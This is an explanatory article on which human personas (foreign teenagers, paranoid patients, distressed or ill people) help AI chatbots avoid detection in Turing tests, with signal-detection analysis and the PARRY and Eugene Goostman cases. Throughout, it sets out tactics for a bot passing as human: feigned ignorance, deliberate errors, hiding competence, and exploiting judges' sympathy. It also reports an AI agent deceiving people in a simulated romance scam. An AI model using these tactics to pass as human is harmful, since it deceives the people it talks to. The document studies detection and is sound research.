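# Which impersonated personas make AI agents hardest for people to detect

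## What it means to detect a bot, and how detection is measured

An AI agent can hold a conversation while posing as a person with a particular age, job, home town and way of writing. The people it talks to sometimes recognise it as a machine, and how often they do depends partly on whom it pretends to be. If two bots run on the same language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, but one poses as a confident adult expert and the other as a teenager writing in a second language, people may well catch one more often than the other.

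Most of the evidence on that difference comes from versions of the Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, in which a person exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to tell human from machine. Changing only a model's instructions can greatly change the result. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 under many sets of instructions, and people took it for human in 6% of games under the worst set and 50% under the best. The 6% is a rough estimate because the worst set was used in only 18 games. The sets also differed in many ways at once, and a figure like 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people mistook real humans for machines.

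### Personas and persona prompts

A persona is the human character an AI system presents, including age, background, condition and manner of writing or speaking. A persona prompt is the written instructions that tell a language model which character to present. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) write in *Who are you?* that the usual method is to assign the model made-up demographics, an occupation and a biography. A prompt can also give a model a goal and no character. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) told some models to convince the other person that they were human, and gave them background on the game and recent news. Other models got the same background plus a character, an introverted young person familiar with internet culture.

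A persona combines three things that experiments rarely test separately. The first is the stated identity, such as being 15, a nurse, or from Lyon. The second is style, which covers spelling, slang, sentence length and tone, as well as accent and hesitation if the bot speaks aloud. The third is limits on what the character knows or can do, such as weak arithmetic or no second language. A bot can claim to be 15 and write like a lawyer, or make a teenager's spelling mistakes without ever mentioning its age. So if a teenage persona fools more people than an expert one, typing errors or expected gaps in knowledge may explain the whole difference, and the claimed age none of it.

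A vulnerable-seeming persona is one that appears to have at least one of four traits, which are youth, illness or impairment, difficulty with a non-native language, and emotional distress. The best-known example is a 2014 contest program that posed as a foreign teenager. The traits appear in conversation in different ways. A bot can claim to be young or ill in one sentence, but imperfect English has to show in every line, and distress tends to change what the whole conversation is about.

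### Two formats of the test

In a two-party test, a judge talks to one witness, who may be a human or a machine, and then says "human" or "machine". The main result is the judged-human rate, the share of conversations in which judges take a witness for human. Even for human witnesses, this rate is well below 100%. Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a two-party test with 500 people, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, and judges accepted only 67% of the real humans. Their explanation is that humans were easy to spot when machines were poor, but as people come to expect more of machines, they mistake more humans for machines.

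In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and tries to pick the human. The machine's judged-human rate in this format, meaning how often the judge picks it as the human, is called its win rate. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

Percentages from two-party and three-party tests are not directly comparable. In a two-party test, the judge compares a single witness with a mental picture of how people write and is free to call every witness human, so a human and a machine could both score 80%. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine. Every verdict for the machine is a verdict against a particular person, so the two rates always add up to 100%. Jones and Bergen (2026) argue that the formats support different kinds of conclusion. In their view, a machine that does well in a two-party test is easy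 to mistake for a human, while one that reaches 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from one. That seems right for the judges and humans in the experiment, but we can infer less about other judges or about humans unlike those who took part.

### A worked example: the Human or Not game

The largest published two-party test is an online game from 2023. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that over 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Chats lasted two minutes, and players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, and each had a persona with a name, age, occupation, location and personality traits. Some wrote impeccably, while others used slang and made mistakes. A few left the chat if the other player "offended" them. Players guessed correctly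 73% of the time when their partner was human and 60% when it was a bot.

The game is now dated, and its design was unusual even for its time. Jones and Bergen objected in 2023 that two minutes was too short for searching questions and that players had to show they were human while questioning their partners. Some of the humans most often mistaken for bots were reusing lines from bots they had met in earlier rounds. The rates also depend heavily on the setting. When Jones and Bergen ran one of the game's published prompts on GPT-4 in their own five-minute test, judges took it for human in 21% of 43 games, about half the 40% rate for the game's bots as a group. Jannai and colleagues broke their results down by topic and tone but not by persona, so the results don't show whether the young characters fooled more people than the old ones. The game's two percentages are still ideal as an exercise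 in measurement.

How often players said "bot" depended both on how well they could tell bots from humans and on how ready they were to say "bot" at all. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the arithmetic. If "bot" is the signal, saying "bot" about a bot is a hit, and saying it about a human is a false alarm. Under the theory's assumptions, each partner seems more or less machine-like to the player, who says "bot" when that impression passes some threshold. Bots seem more machine-like than humans on average, but the two groups overlap a good deal.

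Sensitivity (d') is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that bots and humans make on judges. At zero, judges cannot tell the two apart. Response bias (c) is the distance between a judge's threshold and the point that favours neither answer. When "bot" is the signal, a positive c means the judge leans towards answering "human", and a negative c means the judge leans towards answering "bot".

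d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. In the game, the hit rate was 0.60. Players were right about 73% of humans and called the other 27% bots, so the false-alarm rate was 0.27. The z values are 0.253 for the hit rate and −0.613 for the false-alarm rate, which gives a d' of about 0.87 and a c of about 0.18. Players therefore had a modest ability to tell bots from humans and leaned mildly towards answering "human".

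Separating sensitivity from willingness to accuse matters because a persona can lower the number of bots people catch by changing either one. If the players had kept the same sensitivity but become more reluctant to accuse anyone, with c at 0.6, they would have caught only 43% of the bots and wrongly accused 15% of the humans instead of 27%. The bots would seem to have improved a great deal, even though only the players' willingness to say "bot" had changed.

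According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, where people put the threshold depends mainly on how common they believe the signal to be and on the consequences each kind of mistake would have for them. Jones and Bergen's judges in 2023 leaned towards "machine", unlike the players in the game, perhaps because they assumed that few humans were online or because they hated the idea of being tricked. A judge who fears insulting a sick stranger has a reason to lean towards "human".

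Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d' is unaffected by response bias only if impressions of bots and humans follow normal curves of equal spread, which researchers can check with graded confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. Pooling verdicts from over a million players, some leaning towards "bot" and others towards "human", also tends to understate the typical player's sensitivity. The sign of c depends on what a researcher treats as the signal. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), a study of social media posts, uses AI content as the signal, so its positive values of c also mean a leaning towards "human". Treating "human" as the signal would give the same d' but reverse the sign of c.

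The same bot can score lower in a three-party test than in a two-party one, even when the judges are equally good at detecting it. Under the same assumptions, judges with a d' of 0.87 would mistake the bot for a human 40% of the time in a two-party test, but only about 27% of the time in a three-party test, where they see the bot and a human side by side.

In side-by-side designs, c measures a different bias, because a judge who must pick one of two can't favour "human" in general, only, say, whichever came first. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Beyond pass or fail*, where more than 3,800 human judges read pairs of written answers to short stories, one by a person and one by a model. Judges asked to pick out the AI's answer did better than those asked to pick out the human's, with d' values of 0.77 and 0.27 against GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used features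 such as punctuation and typing errors told GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy. So a low d' may mean that a bot's writing has no tell-tale signs, or that people overlook the signs it has. The study used single written answers, not live chats, but a persona could presumably lower d' in either way, and software may easily detect a bot that people miss.

### Matched human controls

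A false-alarm rate depends on which humans it is measured on, and that choice can reverse a conclusion, because people differ in how often others take them for machines. Jannai and colleagues found that partners in the Human or Not game failed to recognise 31% of the conspicuously polite human players as human, but only 13% of the rude ones. They also give rates for rude bots, and for bots and humans who used stock phrases of AI assistants, so bots can be compared with humans who behave the same way.

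| Chats in *Human or Not?* | Bots called bots | Humans called bots | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Witness was rude or vulgar | 52% | 13% | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Witness used AI-assistant phrases | 68% | 25% | 1.15 | 0.11 |

Sensitivity is nearly the same in both rows: players distinguished rude bots from rude humans about as well as they distinguished bots that used AI-assistant phrases from humans who used them. Rude bots look much harder to detect in the first column of percentages because players judged nearly everyone rude to be human. The comparison is loose because nobody assigned these manners at random, but it shows how misleading a raw detection rate can be.

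The remedy is a matched human control, a real person who has the trait the machine is pretending to have and is judged under the same conditions. In an invented example with the two bots from the beginning, judges catch the teenage bot 65% of the time and the expert bot 60%, so the teenage persona seems easier to detect. The same judges also talk to real teenagers writing in a second language and to real experts. They mistake half of the teenagers and a fifth of the experts for bots. That makes d' 0.39 for the teenage persona and 1.09 for the expert, so the teenage bot is much harder to tell from a real person. Judges caught it often only because they suspected anyone who wrote like that, including real teenagers.

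A human actor is a different kind of control. Turing's original game had a man posing as a woman, and Wellyanto and colleagues revive the idea by having judges chat with someone they know and with an impersonator, who is either a friend of that person or an AI system. This tests fairly whether a machine pretends as well as a human does. It does not show how the same judges would rate people who really have the trait, which is the comparison that matters for a persona that seems ill or distressed.

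Most Turing tests have neither control. In their 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen concede that their human witnesses might have equalled the best model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Their student participants happened to be close to the persona's age, averaging about 21, while the paid online participants averaged 39. Models with the persona won less often among the students, but that may also be because the students were better judges.

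## Why a limited or vulnerable persona might hide a machine

A persona that seems young, ill, distressed or unsure of the language could protect a bot from detection in at least five ways. The persona may excuse the bot's mistakes or give it a reason to conceal what it can do. Judges may question such a person less, may not know how such people really talk, or may see behaviour they think no AI would produce. One bot could benefit from all five at once, but they lead to different predictions about which judges it will fool and for how long.

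### The persona excuses errors

An odd answer suggests that a witness is a machine only if a human would be unlikely to give it. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, played a psychotherapist, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this role let the program converse with little knowledge of the world. A persona who is young, ill or speaks poor English could excuse many more odd answers than a psychotherapist could.

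Bayes' rule shows how much. After each answer, the judge's odds that the witness is a bot equal the previous odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that answer from a bot divided by its probability from the kind of human the witness claims to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bot gives an odd answer 40% of the time, a native-speaking adult 5% of the time, and a 13-year-old writing in a second language 25% of the time. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 if the bot poses as the adult, and 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 if it poses as the teenager. Starting from even odds, three independent odd answers give:

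Adult persona: 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1, so the judge is 99.8% sure it is a bot.

Teenage persona: 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1 to 1, so the judge is about 80% sure.

The bot behaved identically in both cases. Most judges who were 80% sure would still say "bot", so the excuse mainly delays certainty. The judge would need 14 odd answers from the teenager to become as sure as they were after three from the adult. Many tests end before that. The five-minute games in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) had a median length of eight messages.

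Even odds suit a test in which half the witnesses are bots. A judge who starts out thinking that one partner in a hundred is a bot would end up 84% sure that the adult is a bot and only 4% sure that the teenager is. Treating the odd answers as independent also overstates how much the judge can learn from them. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2022) stresses in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* that the signs people read in each other come in correlated clusters. If a single misunderstanding produced all three odd answers, they count as one, and the figures from even odds fall to 89% for the adult and 62% for the teenager.

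People do seem to make allowances of this kind. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, model a listener who weighs what a speaker probably wanted to say against how easily the message could have been garbled:

p(meant | heard) ∝ p(meant) × p(meant → heard)

*Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood* reports an experiment in which American listeners heard sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". Two speakers each recorded the sentences with and without a foreign accent. Listeners more often took the accented version to mean that the daughter had received the candle. The accent made no clear difference for sentences like "the ball kicked the girl", which need two corrections instead of one to make sense, so listeners' allowance for accented speakers has limits. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one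 repeat of the study, by Chen and colleagues in 2026, which succeeded and extended the effect to speakers with language disorders.

A few lines of biography may lead people to excuse a bot's odd language in a text chat, as an accent can in speech. Fairchild and Papafragou (2018), in *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers*, asked 114 readers how much sense written sentences made. "Some people have noses with two nostrils" scored higher when readers thought the speaker was a student from China than when they thought she was from Boston. They also describe earlier recordings of brain activity, in which listeners' usual reaction to grammatical errors disappeared for accented speakers but their reaction to nonsensical words remained. People should therefore be much more willing to excuse a missing article than an irrelevant answer from a second-language persona.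 None of these experiments raised the possibility that the speaker was a machine.

### The persona hides competence

Current models rarely write bad English that a persona would have to excuse. They are more likely to reveal themselves by showing too much knowledge and writing too well, so the telltale sign becomes a flawless message. Suppose, again with invented figures, that judges expect a flawless message from a bot 90% of the time, from the native-speaking adult 45% and from the 13-year-old 10%, and that all other messages are clumsy. The table adds these cases to the earlier one.

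| Three messages in a row (invented figures, even starting odds) | Judge's belief in "bot", adult persona | Judge's belief in "bot", teenage persona |
|---|---|---|
| Odd answers | 99.8% | 80% |
| Flawless messages | 89% | 99.9% |
| Clumsy messages | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A bot that writes perfectly is easier to detect if it claims to be a foreign 13-year-old than if it claims to be an adult. If it claims to be 13 and writes like it, it is almost safe from detection, but so is a bot posing as a careless adult. On these figures, hiding competence protects a vulnerable-seeming persona little more than an ordinary sloppy one. Any larger advantage would have to come from a child or learner having a reason to know little about almost everything and to keep answers short.

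The bottom row also depends on what the judge believes about bots. A judge who knows that bots can misspell on instruction might expect clumsy messages from them 60% of the time, and would then put the chance that the teenager was a bot at 23% instead of 0.1%.

In a 1952 BBC interview quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), Turing said the machine could use tricks such as pausing before it answered or making spelling mistakes. *Learning to Play* describes a chess machine that would reveal itself by playing too well. Studies of current models give some direct support to the idea that limitations can hide a machine. When Jones and Bergen sorted the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, a witness's lack of knowledge was among the most reliable, which makes it useful for a machine to fake ignorance. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025)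 simulated a romance scam by having 22 people text for a week with two partners, one of them secretly an AI agent. Some participants briefly doubted the agent, usually because of how much it seemed to know.

A limited or vulnerable persona can excuse a weak model's errors or hide a strong model's competence. As models improve, the persona's advantage should shrink if it comes mostly from excusing errors and grow if it comes mostly from hiding competence, provided the models can feign ignorance consistently.

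### Judges probe less

It feels unkind to cross-examine someone who says they are ill or frightened. A judge who holds back out of politeness or pity collects less evidence, and judges already collect little. Judges made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see the reaction or tried to override the witness's instructions, but they seldom did either. A distressed witness could plausibly lead even more judges to ask gentle questions and to give the witness the benefit of the doubt at the end.

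Levine's truth-default theory holds that people accept what others tell them without considering that it might be false, until something triggers suspicion. The triggers include hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of psychology laboratories, where assistants often pose as fellow participants and real participants almost never suspect them. Even people asked to look for lies believe more often than they doubt, and they are right about 54% of the time, as Levine notes in *When to believe lies*.

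*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from presuming that people are honest to presuming that a fluent partner is human. Familiarity with AI does not seem to break this habit. In experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, which the University of Michigan describes, people who used generative AI at least every other day still tended to assume that a person had written a message unless told otherwise.

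If nobody suspects anything, any competent bot passes, and its persona hardly matters. The persona starts to matter when the bot makes a mistake, because a persona can explain the mistake before people become suspicious. Gressel and colleagues' agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants accepted its excuse that it was forgetful. Its persona was a healthy professional in their early thirties, though, so the excuse didn't require any vulnerability. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, with people reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away.

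People who suspect they are talking to an AI may accept an assurance that they aren't. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 crisis-line conversations in which clients suspected their counsellor of using AI. The counsellor offered reassurance in 975 of them, and 55% of those clients became less suspicious. These counsellors were human, but a bot can offer the same reassurance.

A Turing test removes people's default trust, because asking whether they are talking to a machine makes them suspicious. Levine's forewarned participants still leaned towards belief, whereas the judges in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test leaned towards "machine", so it is unclear how much benefit of the doubt people still give in a test. Pity for a vulnerable persona might persist better than habitual trust. Either way, personas could rank differently in a laboratory than among people who have no idea that a bot is present.

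### Judges do not know the group

Few adults know how a 13-year-old from another country writes, or how a stroke can affect someone's typing. A bot that plays such a person only has to match the judge's vague idea of one. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, draw on two decades of sociological work in which people try to pass as members of groups they don't belong to. They conclude that judges identify an impostor when the judges' knowledge of what separates members from outsiders exceeds the impostor's fluency. So teachers, parents, clinicians and people who share the trait should catch bots that strangers miss. When posing as a rock climber, for instance, one model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

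Judges who don't know a group will also misjudge its real members. Levine points out that an honest autistic person may seem deceptive, and that a stranger could misread the transpositions that dyslexia causes in Levine's speech or writing. If unfamiliarity protects a bot, judges should mistake bots for humans and matched human controls for bots, so sensitivity (d') should be low. Pity would instead shift response bias (c) towards "human".

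### The behaviour does not fit the judge's picture of an AI

Many people imagine AI as polite, fluent and unemotional, so a sulky, clumsy or tearful persona seems human. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In *Are you an AI?*, 226 of the suspicious clients described AI as lacking empathy. Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish judges cited colloquial language as proof of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in two. Jeff Hancock, whose research Stanford HAI describes, worries that developers could exploit such assumptions to make an AI seem "more human than human".

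A persona only has to remove the differences people look for between a bot and a person. Yan and colleagues found that participants associated AI with fast, scripted replies, while the features that separated bots from humans included a more positive tone and fewer function words (small words such as "the" and "of").

This mechanism should also work mainly through response bias, as rudeness did in the Human or Not game. In a three-party test, however, judges could pick an emotional bot over a calm human more than half the time. Distressed or sarcastic adolescent personas should benefit most. A sweet, grateful sick person might be no harder to detect, since one of Gressel and colleagues' participants briefly suspected the agent because its answers were so nice and caring.

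### Why a persona may backfire

A persona built around one trait can turn into a caricature. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants read descriptions of invented people and guessed whether a human or an AI had written them. They often attributed stereotypical ones to AI, including some that humans had written. This conflicts with the idea that judges who don't know a group are easy to fool, because a stereotype is what those judges expect. The descriptions were static and the participants were looking for AI authorship, so the result may not carry over to chats, but it suggests that matching a judge's expectations too neatly is risky.

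A limited persona is also hard to keep up in a long conversation. Language models tend to write long, tidy messages unless restrained, and a bot posing as a learner must keep making the kinds of mistakes a learner would. With the invented figures above, each flawless message multiplies the odds of "bot" by nine and so cancels one clumsy message. The real effect is probably larger, because a sudden switch from childlike to polished writing is stranger than either style alone. *I Told You So!* reviews research finding that liars generally contradict themselves more than truthful people do and give fewer details.

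Adding more detail is a risky remedy. Deeb, Evans and Vrij (2023) note in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* that truthful people give more detailed, plausible and verifiable information. A persona that names a school, hospital or medicine gives the judge something to check, but one that names none sounds evasive. A limited character has some protection here, because a small child may really not know what the medicine is called, while an adult with a long illness usually does.

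Finally, hard-luck stories are common in fraud. *RealityTest* (2026) collects online threads in which people ask whether they are talking to an AI, and many of them concern scams. If a judge thinks a story of illness and bad luck is five times as common from bots as from real strangers, hearing one multiplies the odds of a bot by five. A judge who was 80% sure that the teenager with three odd answers was a bot would become 95% sure. This overstates the risk of detection in one respect, because someone who suspects a scam may suspect a dishonest human rather than a machine. Distress should backfire most when a request for money follows it.

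### Who should be fooled, and for how long

| Mechanism | Judges most at risk | How long the protection should last |
|---|---|---|
| Excused errors | Those who believe the persona and think such errors normal for it | Until odd answers pile up; less time if the answers make no sense |
| Hidden competence | Those who expect every bot to be fluent and well informed | Until the bot first writes or knows too much |
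| Less probing | Sympathetic people, and anyone with no reason for suspicion | Indefinitely without a trigger; a warning could end it at once |
| Unfamiliar group | Outsiders to the group | As long as no insider joins in; extra time helps an outsider little |
| Wrong picture of AI | Those whose idea of AI is out of date | A whole conversation, but less each year as people's ideas catch up |

Experience with AI should help people detect a machine only when they would otherwise be fooled because they misunderstand AI or expect it to be fluent. So far it seems to help little. In Jones and Bergen's two groups of participants, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Experience with the kind of person being impersonated might help more in some cases. For example, a speech therapist who has never used a chatbot might do better than an AI researcher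 at detecting a bot that feigns a language disorder.

Longer conversations should help judges detect a bot that relies on excuses or feigned ignorance much more than one that relies on their unfamiliarity with the persona's group. If a careless, sarcastic adult persona fools as many people as a sick or frightened child persona, then vulnerability doesn't make the bot harder to detect.

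## Early programs that posed as a paranoid patient and a foreign teenager

The two best-known programs with vulnerable-seeming personas predate today's chatbots. PARRY posed as a hospital patient with paranoia in the early 1970s, and Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in contests between 2008 and 2014. Both matched what people typed against stored patterns and sent back stock replies. They understood very little, so they gave many odd answers that people could attribute to the persona.

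### How PARRY worked

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built PARRY with colleagues as a working theory of paranoia. *Can Expert Judges … Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes the program. An interviewer typed one sentence at a time, and PARRY searched it for signs of malevolence, adjusting three variables called anger, fear, and mistrust. An insult, or a remark that the patient belonged in a hospital, counted as mental harm and raised anger. A mention of electric shocks counted as a physical threat and raised fear. Mistrust rose with the other two. Kind or neutral remarks lowered all three.

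The program then chose a ready-made reply from one of several lists, depending on the type of remark, the topics covered so far and the levels of the three variables. For example, if anger was high while fear and mistrust were moderate, it answered an insult from a list of hostile retorts. When the program recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or started a new one.

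Such replies look like suspicion when they come from a paranoid patient, though from most people they would suggest a failure to understand the question. Colby's draft book chapter *Validation* (1974) includes comments that psychiatrists made while interviewing the program. One psychiatrist, who hadn't been warned that the patient might be a computer, asked why the patient had brought up the underworld. PARRY replied by asking what information the psychiatrist had on it, which the psychiatrist found evasive and "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. When PARRY's answer to a later question didn't fit at all, the psychiatrist called it a non sequitur but attributed it to the illness, suggesting that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

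### The transcript test

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf didn't tell them that one of the two was a program, to avoid irrelevant questions. They then mailed the interviews in pairs, one with the program and one with a patient, to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists, and asked which was which. Colby later repeated the exercise with a version called RANDOM-PARRY, which picked from the same stock replies at random.

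| Who read the transcripts | Program | Replies | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) | 20 (49%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) | 35 (52%) |
| Psychiatrists | RANDOM-PARRY | 69 | 34 (49%) | 35 (51%) |

Later accounts often misreport these results. A news item from Imperial College London, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, states that PARRY fooled 48% of psychiatrists. That figure is actually the share of computer scientists who answered correctly.

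Unlike most later tests, this one had a matched human control. Readers compared a machine posing as a paranoid patient with people who had the diagnosis. The psychiatrists knew such patients well, so unfamiliarity with the group can't easily explain why they did no better than chance.

The 108 verdicts on PARRY are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though, because they concern at most eight pairs of interviews, and only three patients took part, one of them six times. With 41 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists' accuracy runs from about 36% to 67%, so they may have had some ability to tell PARRY from the patients, with a d' as high as 0.6. An assistant also helped PARRY by correcting any misspelled questions before the program received them.

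Nobody who questioned PARRY knew that one of the two patients was a program. Colby notes in his chapter that some interviewers suspected the computer was doing more than passing on messages, but they had not been told to look for a machine. Colby and Hilf concede that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves, and they write that their program "would not pass such a stringent test". The psychiatrists who conducted the interviews asked about the hospital and the patient's worries, the subjects PARRY had replies for.

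### Why random replies did as well

A program that ignored every question did as well as one that tried to answer, and Colby concluded that the test was weak. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the transcripts contained too little information or whether readers accepted almost any reply as fitting the persona.

Colby's other ratings support the idea that the persona made the program hard to detect. He asked psychiatrists to score the interviews for qualities such as anger, delusions and failure to understand language. They rated RANDOM-PARRY as more bizarre than the real patients, more disordered in its thinking and worse at understanding. Ordinary PARRY also scored above the patients on all three. So psychiatrists could see a difference between the program and the patients, but when they had to name the machine, they apparently couldn't tell which of the two the more bizarre answers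 came from. A bizarre answer might come from a bad program or from a very ill person, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

If so, people overlook much more from someone with a severe mental illness than from someone with a foreign accent. They forgive a foreigner's grammar but still notice nonsense, whereas even nonsense didn't give this program away. Random replies from a supposedly healthy patient would presumably have stood out at once, but Colby didn't test that.

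Colby varied how ill the character seemed. A strong version of PARRY had delusions about the Mafia, and its fear and anger rose faster, while a weak version was merely suspicious. Psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the real patients and the weak version as less paranoid. This comparison is the closest either case comes to changing the persona while keeping the program the same. But the psychiatrists rated paranoia, so their scores don't show which version was harder to recognise as a machine.

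### Eugene Goostman's contest results

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko began work on Eugene Goostman around 2000. Veselov told The Calvert Journal for *Man vs machine* (2014) that Demchenko, who came from Odesa, wrote a story about the character, and that they made the boy funny because the city is full of funny people. The boy had a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. When the program had no answer, it took over the conversation by asking a question, often about where the judge lived or worked.

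The program's main results come from contests that Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised. According to their blog, Turing Tests in 2014, the program convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29% in 2012. In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, 30 judges each spent five minutes typing to the program and a hidden person side by side, and ten of them (33%) failed to identify the program as a machine. The character was a Ukrainian boy throughout, so the persona doesn't explain the rise, which is small enough to be due to chance.

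The University of Reading (2014) announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. The claim rested on one sentence in Turing's 1950 paper, where he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, treat the remaining 30% chance of error as a pass mark.

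Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, objected that Turing's 30% was only a forecast for the year 2000, not a pass mark. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a computer plays the game as when a man and a woman play it. Interrogators would still correctly identify a machine that just met the forecast 70% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.74.

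Eugene Goostman fell short even of that. Its ten successes were six judges who called it human and four who answered "unsure". In another account of the contest, Warwick and Shah list one of those six as unsure too. Judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine, but the score sheet let them rate each witness separately, and some called both human. Going by the verdicts in Warwick and Shah's report, the program seemed more human than the person it was paired with in 3 of the 30 chats, equally human in 7 and less human in 20. If a coin toss had settled the seven ties, its win rate would have been about 22%, for a d' of about 1.1. These figures are rough because there were only 30 chats, but the win rate is well below 50%.

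### Did youth and foreignness lower the bar?

Shanahan also complained that the designers "bent the rules" by choosing a 13-year-old Ukrainian, a character with an excuse for communicating poorly. The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the 30 judges, asked in Communications of the ACM whether a chatbot should be allowed to pretend to be 13.

The Calvert Journal asked Veselov about the criticism that judges forgive more ignorance and bad grammar in a foreign child. "Well, adults also don't know everything," he replied. "A lot of people make mistakes in English." He added that English was a second language for him and for many of the developers, and that a chatbot like Eugene was harder to build than it looked. Veselov is right that foreign children aren't the only people with these faults, but he didn't address whether judges forgive them more readily in a foreign child.

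Some chats do show the persona helping the program. In 2012 a judge asked it whether it preferred to wear a dress or trousers to work. It replied that it was too young to make money, and later said that it was 13 and still at school, Shah, Warwick and colleagues report in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*. The judge took it for human. A program posing as an adult would have needed to invent a job and know what people wear to it.

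The persona appears to have played a smaller part in the ten successful chats from 2014. Warwick and Shah acknowledge that it might look like a ploy to gain sympathy and excuse poor English, but they point out that the program seldom revealed it. In six of the ten chats, the program mentioned neither its age nor its country, and it told only one judge that it was 13. Of the six judges who called it human, four thought it was a non-native speaker, but only two thought it was a teenager, and one of those two thought it was a girl. Another judge thought it was an adult native speaker of English.

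The persona's foreignness probably did more to fool judges than its youth, mainly through style. The program wrote phrases such as "Where do you came from", so judges could conclude that it was foreign without being told. Mentioning its age may also have helped, but to tell, we would need to know how often the program gave its age in the 20 chats where judges caught it.

The program's cheek may have mattered as much as its grammar. One judge opened with the typing error "greeting!", and the program answered "Calm down, please." The judge apologised and ended up unsure what the program was. Another judge called the program rude and got the same reply, then decided that it was a foreigner and that the woman in the other window was a machine. Warwick and Shah found the woman's conversation unobjectionable but a bit dull. They think the program did well when it dominated a conversation and often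 failed when the judge did. A program posing as a rude adult could dominate conversations in the same way.

### Real people taken for machines

The organisers use the term "confederate effect" for a judge mistaking a human for a machine. In 2014, judges made this mistake about five of the 30 people paired with Eugene Goostman. The hidden humans in the contests included teenagers and non-native speakers, so some of the errors concern people with the traits the program was imitating.

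In 2008, some judges unknowingly questioned two humans at once. Shah and Warwick, in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, describe one such judge, who questioned two non-native speakers. One, an international student, kept answering questions with questions, and the judge decided he was a machine because he had "missed some questions". The other was just as evasive, but the judge took her for a man. Eugene's makers had built the habit of answering questions with questions into their program, and Warwick and Shah list it among the reasons for the program's success.

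Ignorance could also make real people seem like machines. A journalist who judged the 2008 contest concluded that a woman was a machine because she hadn't heard of Sarah Palin, then running for US vice-president. He took the program in the other window, Eugene Goostman, for an adult woman. In Jones and Bergen's much later tests, a witness's lack of knowledge was a fairly reliable sign of a human. The journalist's reasoning made more sense in 2008, when programs stored few facts and a gap in them was a likely explanation for not knowing something.

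There are fewer cases involving teenagers, and the results are mixed. In 2014 a teenage boy whose messages were full of spelling mistakes suggested to his judge that he might be a foreigner. The judge correctly called him human, but also called the chatbot Eugene Goostman human. A teenage girl in the 2008 contest passed for a British man in his twenties, although a professor who read the transcript years later thought she wasn't human.

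This evidence does not establish an error rate for teenagers or non-native speakers. Judges also sometimes failed to recognize adult native speakers as human. Warwick and Shah report in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that when Warwick served as a hidden human in 2012, none of his six interrogators judged him human. Science 2.0's *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* gives the impression that judges in 2012 mistook humans for machines in 12 out of 13 tests. That is misleading because the paper behind it, *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, presents a selection of transcripts in which judges made that mistake.

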